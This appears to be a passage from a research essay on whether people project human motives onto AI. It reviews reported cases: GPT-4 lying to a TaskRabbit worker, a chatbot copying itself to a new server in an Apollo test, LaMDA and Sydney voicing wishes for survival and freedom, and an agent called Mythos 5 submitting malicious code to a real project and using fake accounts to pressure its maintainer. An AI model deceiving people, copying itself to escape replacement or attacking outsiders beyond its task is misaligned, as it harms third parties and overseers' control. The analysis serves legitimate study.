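General enthusiasm for technology is harder to rule out. If enthusiasm had a correlation of 0.5 with perceived mind and −0.5 with expected harm, it would by itself produce a correlation of −0.25 between the two. The correlation in the AIMS survey is weaker, at −0.15, so in this example perceived mind would make people slightly more worried, and enthusiasm would mask the increase. The negative correlation is therefore evidence against a strong effect of perceived mind on fear, but it can't rule out a modest one.

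As in the experiments, fear may affect how much of a mind people see in AI. AIMS draws a separate sample for each wave, so it shows how the population changes but not whether fear or the perception of a mind changes first in any one person. Researchers could find out by surveying the same people every few months and checking whether those who begin to see a mind in AI become more worried afterwards, or whether the worry comes first.

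## Public reactions to reported AI behaviour

Researchers seldom ask people in surveys what they think AI wants, but commentators often give their opinion when a real system does something surprising. To judge whether they are projecting human motives onto the system, we need to know what it did and what people had told it to do, but popular accounts often leave out the instructions.

### The worker who solved a captcha

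Quanta Magazine reports that in autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on the talk show *Morning Joe* that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had failed to solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. In his account, the model went to TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari concluded that AI can already manipulate people, and the show's co-host called the example terrifying.

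*The TaskRabbit example*, the Alignment Research Center's own record of the test, shows that the testers prompted GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and the fake name Mary Brown. Its overall objective was "ARA", their abbreviation for autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes acquiring resources and making copies of itself. Even if GPT-4 had tried to gain power during the test, it would have been following instructions.

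| | Harari | Quanta Magazine | Alignment Research Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | The Alignment Research Center, although one passage refers to OpenAI's researchers | The Alignment Research Center |
| Whose idea it was to hire a worker | GPT-4's | The researchers' | The researchers' |
| Who operated the website | GPT-4 | The researchers, on the AI's behalf | A researcher, carrying out commands that GPT-4 wrote |
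| How humans helped midway | Not mentioned | They nudged GPT-4 when it forgot what it was doing | A researcher replaced GPT-4's plan to delegate the captcha to another copy of itself with a hint about the worker |
| Who made up the vision impairment | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

Quanta Magazine is right that Harari's version leaves out the most important facts. But the magazine corrected its article on 14 April 2026 because it had misdescribed how humans guided the model. The corrected version still makes GPT-4 look more passive than it was. A researcher did the typing and clicking, but GPT-4 composed the messages to the worker.

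The article also omits that, just before the lie, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The testers marked the only reasoning step that a human wrote, and it was a different one. Quanta Magazine explains the excuse as a statistically likely reason for someone to need help with a captcha. The model may have arrived at it that way, but the lie also helped with the task and fitted the human identity that the testers had supplied.

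According to Quanta Magazine, Harari's version closely follows OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's training and failures that leaves out the prompts and the human help. Vice quoted the last line of the published description, "The human then provides the results." In the full record, however, the worker's second solution arrived too late to use, and the researcher ended the test. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, files the event under AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although the testers set the goal.

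Someone who read only the short version could reasonably conclude that GPT-4 came up with the scheme by itself. That would be factually wrong, but it would not show that human-like language made the reader imagine that GPT-4 had human motives.

Harari went further at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He said evolution shows that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", and he added that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. This is much closer to the reasoning that Pinker, Zador and LeCun criticise, because it applies a lesson about evolved organisms to machines. It is also a poor inference, because even if everything that wants to survive learns to lie, a system that lies may have another reason, such as finishing a job.

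### The chatbot that copied itself

In a lecture at the Royal Institution in July 2025, Hinton told a story about a chatbot whose developers planned to replace it with a different version on another server. The developers then discovered that the chatbot had copied itself to that server. Hinton took this as evidence that it "really doesn't want to be shut down".

Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. According to the magazine, the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a fictional company email saying it was being shut down because the company no longer shared that aim. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to the new server. The magazine concludes that the chatbot didn't care about being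 shut down, and that a human told it to care.

The quoted instructions do not quite support that conclusion either, because the researchers told the chatbot to care about renewable energy and did not mention its survival. Copying itself was a means to the goal it had been given, as blocking the switch was for the humidity controller, so the test is an example of instrumental power-seeking. But the researchers had made copying useful and easy, and had ruled out every competing consideration, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot with an ordinary task would behave.

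It is also unclear whether Hinton was describing this test. He told Quanta Magazine that he based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. His story closely resembles the Apollo scenario, but if he had another test in mind, Apollo's instructions do not explain what happened in it.

### Chatbots that described their own wishes

In 2022, Google software engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that a language model called LaMDA was sentient. Reinecke writes in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that Lemoine's job included chatting with LaMDA to check it for discriminatory speech. Lemoine came to think that Google was depriving LaMDA of its rights as an employee, which Google denied.

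In the conversation Lemoine published, LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being turned off and that this would be like death. But Lemoine had raised the subject of sentience by telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. A model trained to continue a conversation would tend to produce replies consistent with that assumption.

Lemoine went through the early steps of the four-step chain when he attributed a mind and a wish to survive to the machine. He then became its advocate, much as students sympathised with the robot that objected to being switched off.

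The "Sydney" conversations produced more alarm. In February 2023, the New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Roose introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a personality that people hide, and asked what Sydney's might be like. The chatbot replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It later said it loved Roose and urged him to leave his wife.

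Microsoft had built the chatbot, Sydney, to help people search the web, and nobody had told it to court Roose, a journalist. But it talked about power after Roose had invited it to describe hidden desires. Roose wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient, but he was deeply unsettled and worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things.

In both conversations, the chatbot stated its supposed wishes. Anyone who believed it was taking a statement at face value, whereas the projection claim is about people who supply the motive themselves. Reinecke describes a classic experiment that is a better example. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, with no faces or words. The movement was enough for all but one of the viewers to describe the shapes as agents that were, for example, fighting, chasing or wanting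 to escape.

One explanation that Reinecke discusses is that our ancestors were safer seeing too many agents than too few. Someone who mistakes a gust of wind for a predator loses very little, but someone who mistakes a predator for wind may die. If so, people might suspect a machine of hostile intentions out of caution, without imagining that it is like them.

### AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum, similar to Reddit, where only AI agents are supposed to post. Soon after the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, posts appeared about machine consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and the overthrow of humanity. *Bonus* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) quotes one post: "We are not tools. We are the new gods."

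*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes dramatic reactions to Moltbook. Elon Musk spoke of the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site an incredible thing out of science fiction, and later a "dumpster fire". Some people compared it to Skynet, the AI system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

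The agents had a good deal of direction from their owners, who created them, typically gave them simple personality traits and sent them to the site. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that the models had learned from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI. He said a model told to post on Moltbook will write a Reddit-style comment full of familiar ideas about AI.

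Humans may have written some of the posts. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.6 million registered agents, and that outsiders could post as any agent. *On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as calling even the bot-written posts "more puppetry than autonomy".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish human influence from independent activity by looking at when accounts posted. The software that runs many of the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, so an agent acting without human prompting should post fairly regularly. If someone tells an agent to post right away, this disrupts the pattern. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. For example, an account with gaps of 4, 4,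 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours scores about 1.4.

Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored as autonomous and 55 per cent as human-influenced. None of the six kinds of viral content that Li traced, which included claims of consciousness and anti-human manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account.

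The evidence about the manifestos is weaker than this suggests. The first one came from an account with a score of 0.88, between the two groups. Li relies instead on a fall in anti-human content, from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts, after a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and forced owners to reconnect their agents. Li interprets the fall as a sign that people had been prompting this content.

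But the phrase "my human" also became about four times rarer, and Li attributes that phrase to the site's own suggestions. A fall after the restart can therefore have other causes, including a joke growing stale. Li also describes the restart inconsistently, writing in one place that human-operated accounts returned first and in another that autonomous accounts did.

Even at their peak, anti-human posts made up fewer than one in 200 posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), another large analysis of the site, found that most posts were neutral in tone. People who knew Moltbook only from screenshots saw a highly unusual selection of posts, some of them fake. According to Li, Harlan Stewart found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Stewart works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky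 and Soares, so at least one person from the group most worried about AI takeover helped debunk the story.

Readers who took these posts as evidence of a machine's ambitions sometimes mistook a person's motive, such as attracting attention or promoting a cryptocurrency, for the machine's. When an agent did write a post, the hostile words could have come from its training data or its owner's instructions, so the words alone are weak evidence of what the agent would do.

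### Fake accounts in a security test

The alarm over a test in July 2026 is harder to explain as projection, because it came from what an AI system did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking.

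UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

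Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, or specifically told it not to manipulate people. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

Some press coverage described the incident in human terms. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, wrote that the models "went rogue". The Tech Times UK headline *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) implies that the model could have felt pity and chose not to. Arghire's headline, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), stays closer to what the model did. The institute itself gave a more mundane explanation, that the agent was trying to complete its task.

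In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated replays of the incident. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, although if asked directly it would usually answer that this would harm a real person. Adding a further note that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

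During the original test, Mythos 5 said that the people it targeted were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave bad reasons for this, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools. The clearly invalid reasons all supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is hard to analyse. Anthropic reached a similar view of separate incidents involving its models, finding recklessness "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

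### Conduct without a known motive

The maintainer faced the same malicious code and fake accounts whether Mythos 5 was seeking power, was trying to finish its task or had no motive at all. The incident is also evidence of what similar systems may do when given a hard task and open internet access. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. Six of the eight models did so at least once.

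These rates are an imperfect guide to behaviour outside a test. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that researchers were testing their conduct, so their lower rate may not hold in ordinary use.

Motive still matters for predicting what a system will do in other circumstances. If Mythos 5 was pursuing its task, it should have no reason to continue once it has the data, and clearer limits or an easier challenge should help prevent the behaviour. A system that wanted power for its own sake would carry on after finishing the task. According to UK AISI, the agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems, which does not support the idea of a general drive for control.

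In April, three months before the test, a Quanta Magazine article concluded that there was no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and then trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown and take over, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." The incident does not contradict the claim about a will to live, since Mythos 5 was not trying to avoid shutdown. But it undermines the reassurance people may draw from that claim, because an AI system tried to trick real people although no one had told it to, and apparently did so without a will to live.

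GPT-4 had much more human help in the captcha test, where people chose the plan, supplied the false name and operated the website. Mythos 5 invented its own false identities and used them on the live internet. One failed attempt to get code accepted is far from a takeover, but someone who became more worried after reading the institute's report could point to what the model did, without relying on any resemblance between it and a person.

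### Why famous cases cannot isolate the cause

People in these episodes may be reacting to the models' fluent language, which is Mitchell's view, or to their growing capabilities. All of the episodes involve language models, and the ability that makes a model sound human also helps it hire a worker, write code or pose as someone else online. Newer models tend to be both more fluent and more capable.

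Cases in which a machine seems to want something are more likely to become famous, even if people seldom react to AI by expecting human motives. This is because journalists can quote a chatbot that says it wants to be powerful, while a program that silently misroutes a thousand parcels leaves them only a delay to report. The people whose reactions became news, such as Harari, Hinton, Lemoine and Musk, are also too few and too unusual to represent the public.

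Researchers could separate some of these influences by giving volunteers different accounts of the Mythos 5 incident. One group would read what the model did, with extracts from its written reasoning, and another would read only a plain list of its actions. If human-like language frightens people, the second group should be much less worried about losing control of AI than the first. The two groups should differ little if the model's conduct frightens them.
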